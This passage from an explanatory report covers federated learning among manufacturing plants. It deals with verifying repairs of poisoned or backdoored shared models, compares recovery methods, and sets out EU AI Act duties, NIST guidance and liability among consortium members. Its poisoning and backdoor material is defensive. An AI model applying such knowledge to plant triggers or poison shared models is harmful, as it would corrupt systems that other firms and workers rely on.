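A plant can best judge whether a repair worked by testing the repaired model on the affected class or on images containing the known trigger. If the trigger fails on all of 100 test images, the plant can be 95% confident that it works less than about 3% of the time. If the trigger is unknown, a good test score is only weak evidence that the repair worked. Retraining without the plant that sent the poisoned updates is stronger evidence, provided that no other participant sent any.

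| Repair | What the server must have kept | Work for honest plants | Works with secure aggregation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Past shared models | Rounds since that version | Yes |
| Full retraining | Nothing, but plants need their data | A complete training run | Yes |
| FedRecover | All shared models and updates | About a tenth of the rounds | No |
| Crab | Selected models and updates | Fewer rounds than retraining | No |
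| FAUN | Recent bad updates and some clean data | 50 rounds instead of 200 in tests | No |
| PDF | A summary of each participant's updates | 20 rounds for selected participants in tests | No |

A small consortium is usually best off running an earlier version of the model while it retrains. Methods faster than retraining make more sense when a training run takes weeks or some honest members have left. Some researchers whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed suggest having each member train a separate model and merging the models once, so that the consortium could subtract a departing member's model without restarting. The consortium would, however, lose the benefits of training together over many rounds.

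### What rules and guidance ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but applies only to those the Act classes as high-risk. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning, and to limit the harm. The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components, whereas in federated learning the term means altering an update.

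Article 15's security clause concerns unauthorised third parties. It clearly covers an intruder at a plant, but it may not cover an authorised member who sends a bad update. The article also requires resilience to errors and faults, which would include a drifting sensor. In systems that keep learning, it requires developers to reduce feedback loops, such as when a model trains on its own past decisions.

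The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties. They apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws. Most shared factory models probably fall outside both groups:

| Model | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Inspection of circuit boards or other parts | Usually not high-risk, because the model does not become part of the product |
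| Predictive maintenance | Usually not high-risk, unless people's safety depends on its warnings |
| Stopping a machine when a person comes too close | High-risk if it is a safety component and product law requires an outside assessment |
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | High-risk under Annex III |
| Intrusion detection | Usually not high-risk, because the Act's recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity |
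| Rating individual workers from inspection results | High-risk under Annex III |

Lawmakers also negotiated over how the Act should apply to machinery, which has its own EU safety regulation, so machine builders should check the amended text.

Official guidance covers more models but is voluntary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US standards agency NIST, divides poisoning into availability attacks (which this report calls untargeted), targeted attacks, backdoor attacks and model poisoning. It discusses robust aggregation for federated learning but warns that determined attackers can get around it. Its terms are useful in a contract, where "poisoning" alone could mean several things.

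In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance advises operators to understand the risks of AI, decide whether a task needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and a safe way to fail. For a shared model, this supports running a candidate version without letting it act, and making sure the production line can work without the model.

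### Who answers for a model trained by several firms

The AI Act has no separate category for a jointly trained model. It places most duties on the provider, which is the firm that develops a system (or has it developed) and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Firms that use the system in their work are deployers and have fewer duties. If a platform company or leading member supplies a high-risk model to the other members under its own name, it is probably the provider. If nobody takes that role, each plant that puts the model into service for its own use could count as a provider. A plant that substantially modifies a high-risk model, perhaps through extensive fine-tuning, can also become a provider.

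A manufacturer that sells a defective brake part is generally liable for it, even if the consortium's shared model missed the defect because of another plant's update. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers liable for injuries and for damage to private property. If several firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The directive does not cover a plant's own scrap or stoppages, so the members have to settle those losses under their contract.

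That contract should name the provider and specify who can withdraw a version, how quickly members must report a problem, and who pays for retraining if an accidental fault caused it. A member that leaves or is excluded will still have the last model it received, so the contract should also specify whether that member may keep using it.
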